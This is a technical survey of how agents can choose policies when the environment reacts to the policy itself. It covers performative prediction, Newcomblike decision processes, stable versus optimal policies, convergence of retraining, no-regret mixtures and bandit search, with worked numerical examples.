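# Choosing a good policy when the environment's dependence on the policy must be learned by experimentation

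## What it means for an environment to depend on the policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The environment often depends on which policy an agent uses. Applicants rearrange their finances when a bank changes its rule for granting loans, and a side road fills with traffic once a navigation service starts recommending it. Elementary theories of learning and choice assume a fixed environment, so the agent only has to find the policy that does best there. When the environment depends on the policy, the agent cannot search this way, because changing the policy also changes the environment.

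An environment is policy-dependent if its states or rewards depend on the agent's policy itself, not only on the actions the agent takes. The agent seldom knows this dependence beforehand and has to learn it by trying out policies. Decision theorists, economists and machine-learning researchers have studied the problem, mostly in separate literatures with different vocabularies.

A function called the distribution map, D, expresses the dependence. To each policy π it assigns D(π), the distribution of states that π brings about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the map for predictive models whose predictions influence the very outcomes they are meant to predict. A model in use counts as a policy, and the states are the data it then meets. The objective, u(s, π), scores policy π in state s. The policy value is the expected score of a policy on the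 distribution that this same policy brings about:

V(π) = E[u(s, π)], with s drawn from D(π).

The policy enters this formula twice, once through the score and once through the distribution, and ordinary methods of optimisation allow only for the first. (Perdomo and colleagues minimise a loss where the formula maximises a score, which changes nothing but the sign.)

The map from π to D(π) rests on two assumptions. The first is that the map does not change over time, so the same policy deployed at two different times produces the same distribution. The second is that D(π) describes the environment after it has finished reacting, however long that takes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, while loan applicants may need years to work out how a new scoring model treats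 them.

### Responding to actions and responding to policies

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The policy affects the states and rewards only through the actions it picks. For example, a driver who always turns left sees different streets from one who always turns right. If two policies produce the same actions, the states and rewards have the same probabilities under both.

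*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops this restriction. In its Newcomblike decision process, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. The reward for an action is well defined even under a policy that never takes it. We can therefore test for policy-dependence by holding the action fixed, varying the policy, and checking whether the distribution of outcomes changes.

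Their example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers do not know which it chose. The car has fewer accidents on careful days, which presumably outweighs the longer journeys, so the experiment supports careful driving. The manufacturer then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars yield, so they cut them off and deny them right of way. Journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested, and part of the safety gain disappears. The action "drive carefully today" is the same in both settings, but other drivers respond to the policy behind it, which has changed.

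*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) describes the same structure by giving each policy π its own decision process M(π), because the chosen policy alters the rewards and transition probabilities that the learner faces. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which all policies share one process.

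An environment can depend on the policy without being able to read it directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions users, markets and institutions that form expectations about an agent and act on them. Bell and colleagues remark that even someone who has the agent's source code may find it infeasible to extract the exact action probabilities, but can always estimate them by running the code many times. The other parties may also respond irrationally, as when drivers bully a cautious self-driving car out of irritation. This is one reason a policy-dependent environment need not be a game in the economist's sense.

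### Newcomb's problem in numbers

The best-known policy-dependent environment is Newcomb's problem, which is named after the physicist William Newcomb and which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to two-box.

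Bell and colleagues give a numerical example of this. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor, which knows p, fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing gives a reward of 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing gives 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty. The expected reward is therefore 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing, so two-boxing gives exactly 5 more whatever the policy.

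Now take the value of the whole policy:

V(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

This rises with p. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10, and one that always two-boxes gets 5. Both statements are true of the same game because the first compares actions under a fixed policy, while the second compares policies, each with the box contents it leads to.

Whether a situation counts as policy-dependent can depend on a small detail. In most versions of the puzzle, the predictor guesses the agent's action itself, with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues observe that an ordinary decision process can represent this version. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing yields $990,000 on average and two-boxing yields $11,000. These averages depend only on the action, so an agent that tries each action a few times will find the better one. Bell and colleagues consider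 their own version more realistic for AI, since a program can act pseudo-randomly while the distribution behind its choices remains predictable.

### Optimal and stable policies

A policy affects its expected score both directly and through the environment it brings about. Let V(π, π′) be the expected score of policy π in the environment that policy π′ brings about, so that V(π) = V(π, π).

An optimal policy π has the highest policy value, meaning that V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every alternative π′. The literature on predictions calls such a policy "performatively optimal". A stable policy π is a best reply to the distribution it brings about, so V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every π′. Here each alternative is evaluated in the environment that π produces. Stability is closely related to the decision-theoretic notion of ratifiability. A ratifiable policy selects only actions that are best given that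 the agent follows that policy.

In Newcomb's problem, the only stable policy is to always two-box, and it has the lowest value of any policy. One-boxing is optimal but unstable, since an agent that is certain to find the box full would get 15 instead of 10 by taking both boxes.

In some other games, the optimal policy is also stable. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. Bell and colleagues score survival as 10 and death as 0. An agent that stays in Damascus with probability p has a value of 20p(1 − p), which peaks at 5 when p = 1/2, while always choosing the same city is worth 0. The optimal policy is stable here, but it is random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy among its best. A game can also have several stable policies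 of unequal value. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who samples from the agent's own policy, with a payoff of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a is stable and worth 2, always choosing b is stable and worth 1, and choosing a with probability 1/3 is stable and worth 2/3.

The stable and optimal choices can differ even without an adversary. Perdomo and colleagues consider a forecaster of a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the forecaster announces a probability of heads of 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. The parameter ε measures how strongly the announcement affects the true probability. Under squared error, the stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable forecaster announces 75% when x = +1, and heads comes up 75% of the time.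 The optimal forecaster announces about 83%, and heads comes up about 77% of the time. The optimal forecast is too high, but its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the more extreme announcement makes the coin more predictable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish the two ways of doing well. Learning means scoring better in the current environment, while steering means changing the environment so that better scores are possible. A stable policy has nothing more to gain from learning, but it may not have achieved any of the gains available from steering.

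Stability is easier to verify than optimality. An agent can collect data under its current policy and check whether any other policy does better on those data. If none does, the current policy is stable. No such check exists for optimality, because data gathered under one policy do not generally show how another would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

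### The Surprise Game

A game in which the player chooses one number shows most of these features. It comes from *UDT1.01*, a series of posts by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor on a form of decision theory for agents with limited computing power.

The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. A fight pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The agent's policy is the probability p of fighting, and the monster is prepared with probability q. The distribution map is q = p, so the more likely the agent is to fight, the more likely the monster is to be prepared.

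Against a monster with readiness q, a policy p earns

V(p, q) = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − q) = 0.5 + p(0.5 − q).

If q were a fixed number, this would be a straight line in p, and the agent should either always fight or never fight (or would be indifferent, at q = 1/2). Putting in q = p gives the policy value:

V(p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The curve is at 0.5 for an agent that never fights and at 0 for one that always does. Its slope is 0.5 − 2p, so it peaks at 0.5625 when p = 1/4.

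The stable policy is a different one. The best reply is always to fight when the monster's readiness q is below 1/2, and never to fight when it is above 1/2. Neither of these policies is a best reply to the monster it produces, because the monster is always ready if the agent always fights and never ready if it never fights. The two actions are equally good only at q = 1/2, so p = 1/2 is the only policy that is a best reply to itself, and therefore the only stable one. It is worth 0.5, no more than never fighting.

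The two policies differ because a best reply ignores one of the two effects of raising p. The direct effect is 0.5 − q per unit, the advantage of fighting over safety against the monster as it now is. The indirect effect is −p per unit, because the monster becomes readier and this lowers the agent's reward whenever it fights. A best reply takes only the direct effect into account, and that effect is zero at p = 1/2. At the optimum, p = 1/4, the direct effect of +0.25 and the indirect effect of −0.25 cancel. Fighting then earns 0.75 on average and safety earns 0.5, but the agent should still fight only a quarter of the time. The whole gain from moving from p = 1/2 to p = 1/4 comes from steering the monster to be less ready, since every policy earns 0.5 against the old monster.

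An agent could reach an overall fighting rate of 1/4 by tossing a coin before each round and playing p = 0 on heads and p = 1/2 on tails. If the monster responds to the overall rate, its readiness is 1/4 and the agent earns 0.5625. If it responds to the policy the coin selected, the agent earns V(0) half the time and V(1/2) the other half, for an average of 0.5. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, draws this distinction and adopts the second reading for mixtures of policies. In the Surprise Game as stated, the policy is the single number p, and the monster responds to p.

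### Older roots in economics

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast published with authority would change the activity it forecast and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, gave the classic reply. If outcomes and forecasts both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, then some forecast must equal the outcome it causes. That forecast is a stable point, but the argument does not show that its outcome is desirable. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in richer models of otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Lucas, in *Econometric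 Policy Evaluation* (1976), moved the question from forecasts to policies with what became known as the Lucas critique. He argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted under the old policy cannot validly compare new ones. He proposed treating the parameters of people's behaviour, θ, as a function θ(λ) of the policy's parameters, λ, and estimating that function. In the terms used here, θ(λ) is the part of the distribution map that the government does not know.

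### What the agent may not know

An agent that knows both the distribution map and the objective doesn't need experiments, because it can calculate the optimal policy, as above. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a good enough simulation of the environment has much the same effect, since it lets the agent try out policies without deploying them in the real world.

Otherwise the agent has to deploy policies. A deployment is one experiment, in which the agent puts a policy into use and observes the effects. It may last many rounds, and a longer deployment gives a more precise estimate of D(π). The agent's existing knowledge determines what else it can learn from the deployment.

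In the literature on predictions, the objective is usually known and the map unknown. A bank knows what a default costs it, but not how applicants will react to its next scoring model. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, stress how much a single deployment reveals. The agent receives samples of the states and can score any policy on them, so it can estimate V(π′, π) for every alternative π′ after deploying only π. If the map were constant, one deployment would be enough to find the best policy, apart from sampling error. In the Surprise Game, an agent that deploys p = 1/2 finds the monster prepared about half the time. It can work out that every policy would earn 0.5 against this monster, but not how prepared the monster would be for an agent with p = 1/4.

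If the objective is also unknown, the agent may receive only a score for the policy it used. Statisticians call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who sees only the payouts of the slot machines he plays. An agent that deploys p = 1/2 then learns only that this policy scores about 0.5, and can't infer how other policies would perform even against the same monster.

The remaining combination, a known map and an unknown objective, is easier. Suppose the agent knows that q = p but doesn't know the reward for each outcome. Any policy that sometimes fights and sometimes plays safe will eventually produce a safe round, a fight with a ready monster and a fight with an unready one. Once the agent has seen the reward for each, it can calculate which policy is best.

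Experiments cost something, because the agent lives with the results of a bad policy for as long as it tries that policy. Regret measures this cost. It is the total value lost, over all rounds, compared with using the optimal policy π* throughout:

Regret(T) = the sum, over rounds t = 1 to T, of V(π*) − V(π_t),

where π_t is the policy used in round t (and one takes the expectation if the agent chooses its policies at random). In the Surprise Game, each round at p = 1 costs 0.5625 and each round at the stable policy costs 0.0625. The second figure looks small, but an agent that settles at p = 1/2 pays it for ever, and after a thousand rounds has lost 62.5. To keep the average loss per round shrinking towards zero, the agent has to approach the optimal policy, and has to do so without spending too many rounds on poor ones.

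### Five views on how to search

Researchers disagree about which of five approaches an agent in this position should take. The first is to compute the best policy for the data it now sees, deploy it, and repeat until the policy stops changing. The second is to treat each whole policy as one option to try, and compare the results. The third is to spend experiments on estimating the distribution map, then calculate the best policy from the estimate. The fourth is to improve the policy in small steps, following an estimate of the slope of V that includes the environment's reaction. The fifth is to pick the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the environments the agent cannot rule out, rather than rely on a single best estimate.

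## First view: keep re-optimising until the policy stops changing

Most organisations that use predictive models already follow the first approach, often without thinking about policy-dependence. They train a model on recent data, deploy it, and retrain it on the data that follow. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes this as the one way of coping with policy-dependence that is always available. If the policy stops changing, it is stable, meaning that retraining on the data it generates returns the same policy. On the first view, the agent should aim for a stable policy.

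One argument for this view is that the agent can check from its own data whether a policy is stable, but not whether it is optimal. A stable policy also ends the cycle of retraining, which an optimal policy may not do. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one-boxing is optimal, but a team that retrains routinely would abandon it after one round. The search also needs little deliberate exploration, since the agent always deploys the policy that looks best on its latest data.

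### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues call the basic procedure repeated risk minimisation. A policy here is a list θ of d numbers, such as the weights of a credit model. The agent minimises a loss ℓ(s, θ), which is a score with its sign reversed. It collects data under its current policy θ_t and computes the best reply to them:

θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(s, θ)], with s drawn from D(θ_t).

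A stable policy is one for which G(θ) = θ. Whether the procedure finds one depends on three constants.

- L is the sensitivity, a bound on how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the policy. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other. If every applicant shifts a feature by 0.3 when the bank changes a weight by 1, then L = 0.3.
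- β is the smoothness of the loss. It bounds how much the slope of the loss in θ changes per unit of change in the data.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a lower bound on how sharply it curves upwards in θ. A loss with a large γ is a steep-sided bowl, and tilting it slightly barely moves its lowest point.

The procedure converges if ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1. To see why, take two policies θ and θ′ a distance Δ apart. Their distributions are at most LΔ apart, so switching from one distribution to the other changes the slope of the expected loss at any given point by at most βLΔ. At the point G(θ′) the slope under D(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) minimises the loss there. (A minimum at the edge of the permitted range needs an extra line of argument.) Under D(θ), the slope at that same point is therefore at most βLΔ. The loss curves by at least γ, so a point with so small a slope lies within βLΔ/γ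 of the minimum under D(θ), which is G(θ). Hence

|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ ρ · |θ − θ′|.

When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two policies closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one stable policy, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to the stable policy is at most ρ^t times the original distance. A thousandfold reduction takes at most ten rounds when ρ = 0.5, but can take nearly 700 when ρ = 0.99.

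The coin forecaster from the previous section converges quickly. When both of its parameters are 0.2, the best reply to θ is 0.2 + 0.2θ. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, which approach the stable value of 0.25.

Every condition is needed, and Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each. In one, a forecaster chooses the forecast θ to minimise squared error, but the outcome is 1 + Lθ. When L = 1, the outcome is always one unit above the forecast, so no stable forecast exists.

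In practice the conditions can be stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit model on 18,357 real credit records, while applicants adjust three of their ten features to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivities but not at high ones. A variant that takes a single gradient step per round also converged at low sensitivities, although none of the settings met the theoretical condition for that variant.

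### Best replies in the Surprise Game

The Surprise Game fails the curvature condition because the agent's score against any given monster is linear in p. So γ = 0, and no positive sensitivity is low enough.

Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.4. It finds the monster ready 40% of the time and switches to the best reply, p = 1. Now the monster is always ready, so the agent switches to p = 0. Then the monster is never ready, and the agent goes back to p = 1. It alternates forever between earning 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.25, half of what it would get by never fighting. In Perdomo and colleagues' counterexample for a loss without curvature, retraining also jumps between the two ends of the range, however weakly the environment responds.

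Smaller steps stop the jumping. The slope of the agent's score against the current monster is 0.5 minus the monster's readiness, which comes to 0.5 − p. An agent that adds a tenth of this slope to p in every round closes a tenth of its distance to p = 1/2 each time, and ends at the stable policy with a value of 0.5. (The slope leaves out the monster's reaction, unlike the slope that the fourth view uses.)

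Adding a curved penalty also works, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest it for losses that have no curvature of their own. If the agent subtracts p² from its score, then γ = 2 and ρ = 1/2, and retraining converges to p = 1/6. This policy scores 0.556 in the original game, close to the optimum of 0.5625, but only by luck, because the penalty happens to push p downwards, as does the indirect effect that best replies ignore. Subtracting (1 − p)² would stop the jumps equally well, but the agent would settle at p = 5/6, which scores only 0.222. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that forcing ρ below 1 in this way may remove the stable policies that made the original problem interesting.

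### When a single stable policy is hard to find

Retraining can fail to reach a stable policy when ρ is 1 or more. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding even one approximately stable policy is PPAD-complete once ρ slightly exceeds 1, so an efficient method of any kind is unlikely to exist for the general case.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The model problem uses an enormous network where each point has at most one way in and one way out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path. The given path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A PPAD-complete problem, such as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, is as hard as any in the class.

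The proof rests on the fact that an environment can encode an almost arbitrary function. Suppose the agent minimises squared error and the environment answers policy θ by placing all the data at the point g(θ). The best reply to θ is then g(θ) itself, and a stable policy is a fixed point of g. Computer scientists already knew that finding fixed points of continuous functions is PPAD-hard. To get ρ close to 1, Anagnostides and colleagues take a hard function T and set

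g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

This function has the same fixed points as T. For small λ it is barely more sensitive than the function that returns θ unchanged, for which ρ = 1.

The problem remains hard even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the policy. How far ρ must exceed 1 for this hardness to apply depends on the accuracy required. If the agent tolerates an error of ε, the problem is already hard at ρ = 1 + ε/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for an error of 0.001. Efficient algorithms still exist in a narrow band closer to 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that learns about the environment only by computing best replies must compute exponentially many of them in the worst case.

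These are worst-case results about policies with many parameters, and an actual environment may be much easier. When the policy is a single number and the environment responds continuously, the agent can find a stable policy by repeatedly halving the range of values it searches.

### Mixing policies

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the obstacle by letting the agent randomise over policies. The agent draws a policy from a mixture, and the environment responds to the policy drawn, not to the mixture. They call the mixture stable if no single policy would have had a lower expected loss on the pooled data from all the draws.

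In their example, a forecaster predicts an outcome that is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher, and the loss is squared error. No single forecast is stable, and retraining on only the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. If the forecaster instead starts from 0 and retrains on all its past data, its next forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. Half the outcomes are zeros and half are ones, and the best single forecast for such data is 1/2. A mixture of these forecasts is therefore very nearly stable. It is also close to optimal, since 1/2 is the optimal forecast.

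Thresholds like this are common. Farina and Perdomo mention public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A student's actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can change it abruptly. The sensitivity L is then infinite, and the theory of retraining above does not apply.

Their general result concerns "no-regret" algorithms, a standard family in online learning. The regret in this name differs from the regret defined in the previous section, so "hindsight regret" is a clearer term for it:

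Hindsight regret(T) = Σ ℓ(s_t, θ_t) − the minimum over θ of Σ ℓ(s_t, θ), summing over rounds t = 1 to T.

Hindsight regret measures how much worse the agent does than the best fixed policy would have done on the data that the agent's own policies produced. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the optimal policy in the environment that the optimal policy would have produced. An algorithm is no-regret if its hindsight regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever data arrive.

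Farina and Perdomo proved that if an agent runs any such algorithm for T rounds, the mixture that gives equal weight to the T deployed policies is stable up to an error of hindsight regret(T)/T. On the observed data, no fixed policy beats the deployed ones by more than this amount per round. Stability is defined by the same comparison, but with expected losses instead of sampled ones. The agent fixes θ_t before the environment draws s_t, so each round's sampling error has mean zero given everything that came before, and the errors sum to zero in expectation. The argument uses no property of the distribution map, so the result holds however strongly or abruptly the environment responds to the policy.

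In the Surprise Game, the agent that jumps between p = 0 and p = 1 is not running a no-regret algorithm. It earns 0.25 per round against a monster that is ready half the time, while any fixed policy would have earned 0.5 against the same monster. Gradient steps that shrink over time are no-regret, and they lead to p = 1/2 because the only stable mixture in this game puts all its weight on that policy.

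Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several agents in one environment, such as competing navigation services. If each runs a no-regret algorithm, their joint record of play is stable for all of them. Earlier convergence results for many agents required the square root of the sum of their squared ρ values to be below 1, a condition that is harder to meet with more agents.

This generality comes with a weaker kind of stability, because the comparison allows only one alternative for the whole pool of data. In the threshold example, the outcome is always 1 when the forecaster announces exactly 1/2, so a forecast of 1 would have been perfect on those data. The mixture still counts as stable, because a constant forecast of 1 does badly on the rest of the pool.

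### How many deployments a stable mixture takes

Each round of a no-regret algorithm is a deployment. For gradient descent on a convex loss, Farina and Perdomo's bound on the error after T deployments is 1.5/√T, in units where the largest slope times the width of the permitted range is 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 from this bound takes 22,500 deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

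They reduced the number of deployments to about d·log(1/ε) for an error of ε, ignoring smaller factors, with roughly 1/ε² observations in each. Their method is a cutting-plane algorithm, which generalises the halving of a range. If the policy is one number, the agent deploys the midpoint and checks whether the loss on the resulting data falls as the number rises. If it does, the agent discards the lower half. If the policy is d numbers, the agent deploys a point well inside the remaining region and measures the average slope of the loss on the data. Because the loss is convex, every policy on the uphill side would do worse on these data, so the agent discards that side. Each cut shrinks the region by a roughly constant factor, and it takes about d·log(1/ε) cuts to reduce the region to a width of ε.

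The region now contains only alternatives that might still beat every deployed policy, each on that policy's own data. Once the region is small enough, no alternative can beat all the deployed policies by more than ε, so the agent needs no more deployments. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that the deployed policies can be weighted so that no alternative beats them by more than ε on weighted average. The agent computes these weights from the slopes it has recorded. The region need not contain a stable policy at any stage, so the method also works in environments that have none.

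No method can do much better when high accuracy is required. Farina and Perdomo constructed environments in which a deployment reveals only the value and slope of an unknown convex function at one point. The average of any stable mixture is close to the minimum of this function, so the known lower bound for finding that minimum also applies here. When ε is below roughly 1/d, some environments require on the order of d·log(1/ε) deployments.

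Farina and Perdomo also showed that an agent can replace the mixture with the average of its policies if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ρ is at most 1. The average is then itself a stable policy, with the same error. The mixture must satisfy a slightly stronger form of stability, which compares slopes instead of losses, and the cutting-plane method ensures this given enough observations per deployment. The result covers the boundary case ρ = 1, where retraining can cycle forever. For example, if a forecaster minimises squared error and the outcome is 1 − θ when the forecast is θ, retraining from 0 alternates between 1 and 0, but their average, 1/2, is stable. When ρ is below 1, the number of deployments this approach needs doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas the number of retraining rounds does.

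Averaging can fail above the boundary. In the threshold example, the mixture averages about 1/2, but no single forecast is stable, including that average.

The guarantee for mixtures requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example where the agent chooses θ between 0 and 1, the data point s always lands exactly on that θ, and the loss is 1 − (s − θ)², so the agent would do better further from the data. Every mixture here falls short of stability by at least 1/4. Neural network losses are generally not convex in the network's parameters, so the guarantee does not cover them directly.

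### How far a stable policy can be from an optimal one

So far the results concern reaching stability, and a stable policy may have a low value. Perdomo and colleagues limit the damage with a bound on the distance between any stable policy and any optimal one:

|θ_optimal − θ_stable| ≤ 2KL/γ.

K is an upper limit on how much the loss changes per unit of change in the data. The bound requires a finite K, a finite sensitivity L and a strongly convex loss.

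The bound follows from comparing the two policies' losses. On the stable policy's data, the curvature of the loss makes the optimal policy's loss higher than the stable policy's by at least γ/2 times the squared distance between the policies. But the optimal policy's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable policy's loss on the stable policy's data. Switching from the stable policy's data to the optimal policy's data must therefore lower the optimal policy's loss by at least γ/2 times the squared distance. This switch can lower the loss by at most KL times the distance, so γ/2 times the squared distance is at most KL times the distance. Dividing both sides by the distance gives the bound.

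For the coin forecaster, γ = 2, L = 0.2 and K is at most 1 if announcements stay between 0 and 1. The bound on the distance is therefore 0.2, and the actual distance between 1/4 and 1/3 is 0.083. For the Surprise Game, the bound gives no limit because γ = 0.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst policy available. The data land at Lθ, and the loss is −βθs + (γ/2)θ². Set β and γ to 1, L to 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. On its own data each policy has a loss of

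0.5θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ².

The best policies are therefore −1 and 1, and the worst is 0. The best reply to any θ is 0.75θ, so ρ = 0.75 and retraining converges to 0.

An agent that starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.25. On its current data, switching to 0.75 appears to lower the loss to −0.28, but the data change after the switch and the loss rises to −0.14. In every later round, the switch again appears to lower the loss but actually raises it, until the agent reaches 0, where no switch appears to help. Widening the range of θ can make the shortfall arbitrarily large. The distance bound holds here but is useless, because it allows a distance of 1.5 and no policy is more than 1 away from the stable one.

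In the same example, the policy θ = 0 is both stable and optimal if the sensitivity L is below 0.5. In general, Miller and colleagues find that the stable policy stops being optimal at L = γ/(2β), half the level at which retraining stops converging. Between these two thresholds, retraining still converges, but to the worst policy. The agent cannot detect this from the data it collects at the end, because at θ = 0 all the data are zero whatever L is.

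### The defenders' reply

Defenders of stability can answer that the bad case arises only when the environment responds fairly strongly to the policy, and that finding an optimal policy is much harder than finding a stable one. Farina and Perdomo observe that every known algorithm for finding optimal policies makes substantial simplifying assumptions about the distribution map, while finding a stable mixture requires none. This is a fair point about what an agent can achieve, but it doesn't make the stable policy any more valuable. Farina and Perdomo consider it an open problem to find natural conditions under which stable policies are also optimal.

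An agent can check stability from its own data, but a policy that looks almost stable can be very far from the stable one. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) compare two environments for someone forecasting a yes-or-no event. In the first, the event is slightly more likely than announced, say by one percentage point, up to a maximum of 99%. In the second, it is one point less likely, down to a minimum of 1%. The only stable forecast is 99% in the first environment and 1% in the second. But in both, every forecast is within one point of its own best reply, so a check with a small tolerance will pass any of them.

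Mahrous and Di Pietro use this pair to prove a limit on prediction sets, which are sets of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They measure sensitivity, L, by the largest change in the probability of any event. If L is 1 or more, a method with a finite amount of data can guarantee this coverage at the stable policy in every such environment only if its sets sometimes include every possible outcome. If L is below 1, the data required grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9.

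Hardt defends retraining itself, even where the environment responds strongly. He assumes that some part of the outcome does not depend on the policy. A video's watch time, for example, may depend partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the platform's own prediction. If f is the prediction and f* the quality, the average watch time is αf* + βf, where β is now the strength of the feedback. Retraining with squared error and a penalty of δf² gives

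f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ).

This converges whenever 1 + δ is larger than the absolute value of β, and the limit is a positive multiple of f*. A platform that retrains with a large enough penalty therefore ends up ranking videos by quality, even if it influences watch time much more than quality does.

Retraining with a penalty generally does not converge to a stable policy for the original objective. With α = 1 and β = 3, the stable prediction without the penalty is −f*/2, which ranks the best videos last. With a penalty of δ = 6, retraining converges to f*/4, which ranks them first. Hardt's result supports retraining with a penalty in environments of this kind, but it does not show that stability is the right target.

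He also shows that, in this model, two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. The coin forecaster's best reply has the same linear form. Its first two rounds take θ from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.24. The second move is a fifth of the first, so the feedback strength is 0.2, and the forecaster can calculate the stable value of 0.25 without retraining again. But if it knows that the response is linear, it can also calculate the optimal value of 1/3 from the same two numbers, so it no longer has a reason to stop at the stable value.

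## Second view: try whole policies and compare the results

Retraining can end at a bad policy because the agent never compares how well different policies do, each in its own environment. In the example by Miller and colleagues, an agent could avoid the worst policy by deploying θ = 0 and θ = 1 in turn and keeping the better one. On the second view, an agent should always search this way, treating each whole policy as one option, deploying it, recording its score, and returning most often to the policies that score well.

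The main argument for this view is that a deployment measures the policy value directly. The score comes after the environment has reacted, so it includes the reaction, and the agent doesn't need to know how or why the environment reacts. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that spends a while always one-boxing and a while always two-boxing will prefer one-boxing without any theory of predictors. The method works even if the agent sees only its score and knows neither the objective nor the distribution map.

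This makes the search a bandit problem in which each policy is one "arm" of a slot machine. With k policies, standard algorithms keep regret to roughly √(kT) over T rounds. But a policy is usually a list of real numbers, so there are infinitely many. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013), in *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces*, note that without any assumption about the payoffs, every algorithm does no better than random guessing on some large problems. The second view therefore assumes that similar policies lead to similar environments and have similar values. As before, the environment must also settle within each deployment and not depend on earlier ones.

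### What a grid of policies costs

The simplest method is to lay a grid over the policies and run a standard bandit algorithm on the grid points. Suppose a policy consists of d numbers and the grid has spacing h. The grid then has about h^(−d) points, and the agent pays for it in two ways. The best grid point may fall short of the optimal policy by an amount proportional to h, which costs about hT over T rounds. Finding the best grid point costs about √(h^(−d)·T). A finer grid lowers the first cost and raises the second. They balance at h = T^(−1/(d+2)), where the regret is of order

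T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

The average loss per round is then about T^(−1/(d+2)). Ignoring constants, an agent needs 10^(d+2) rounds to bring it down to 0.1. That is a thousand rounds for a policy with one parameter and a trillion for a policy with ten.

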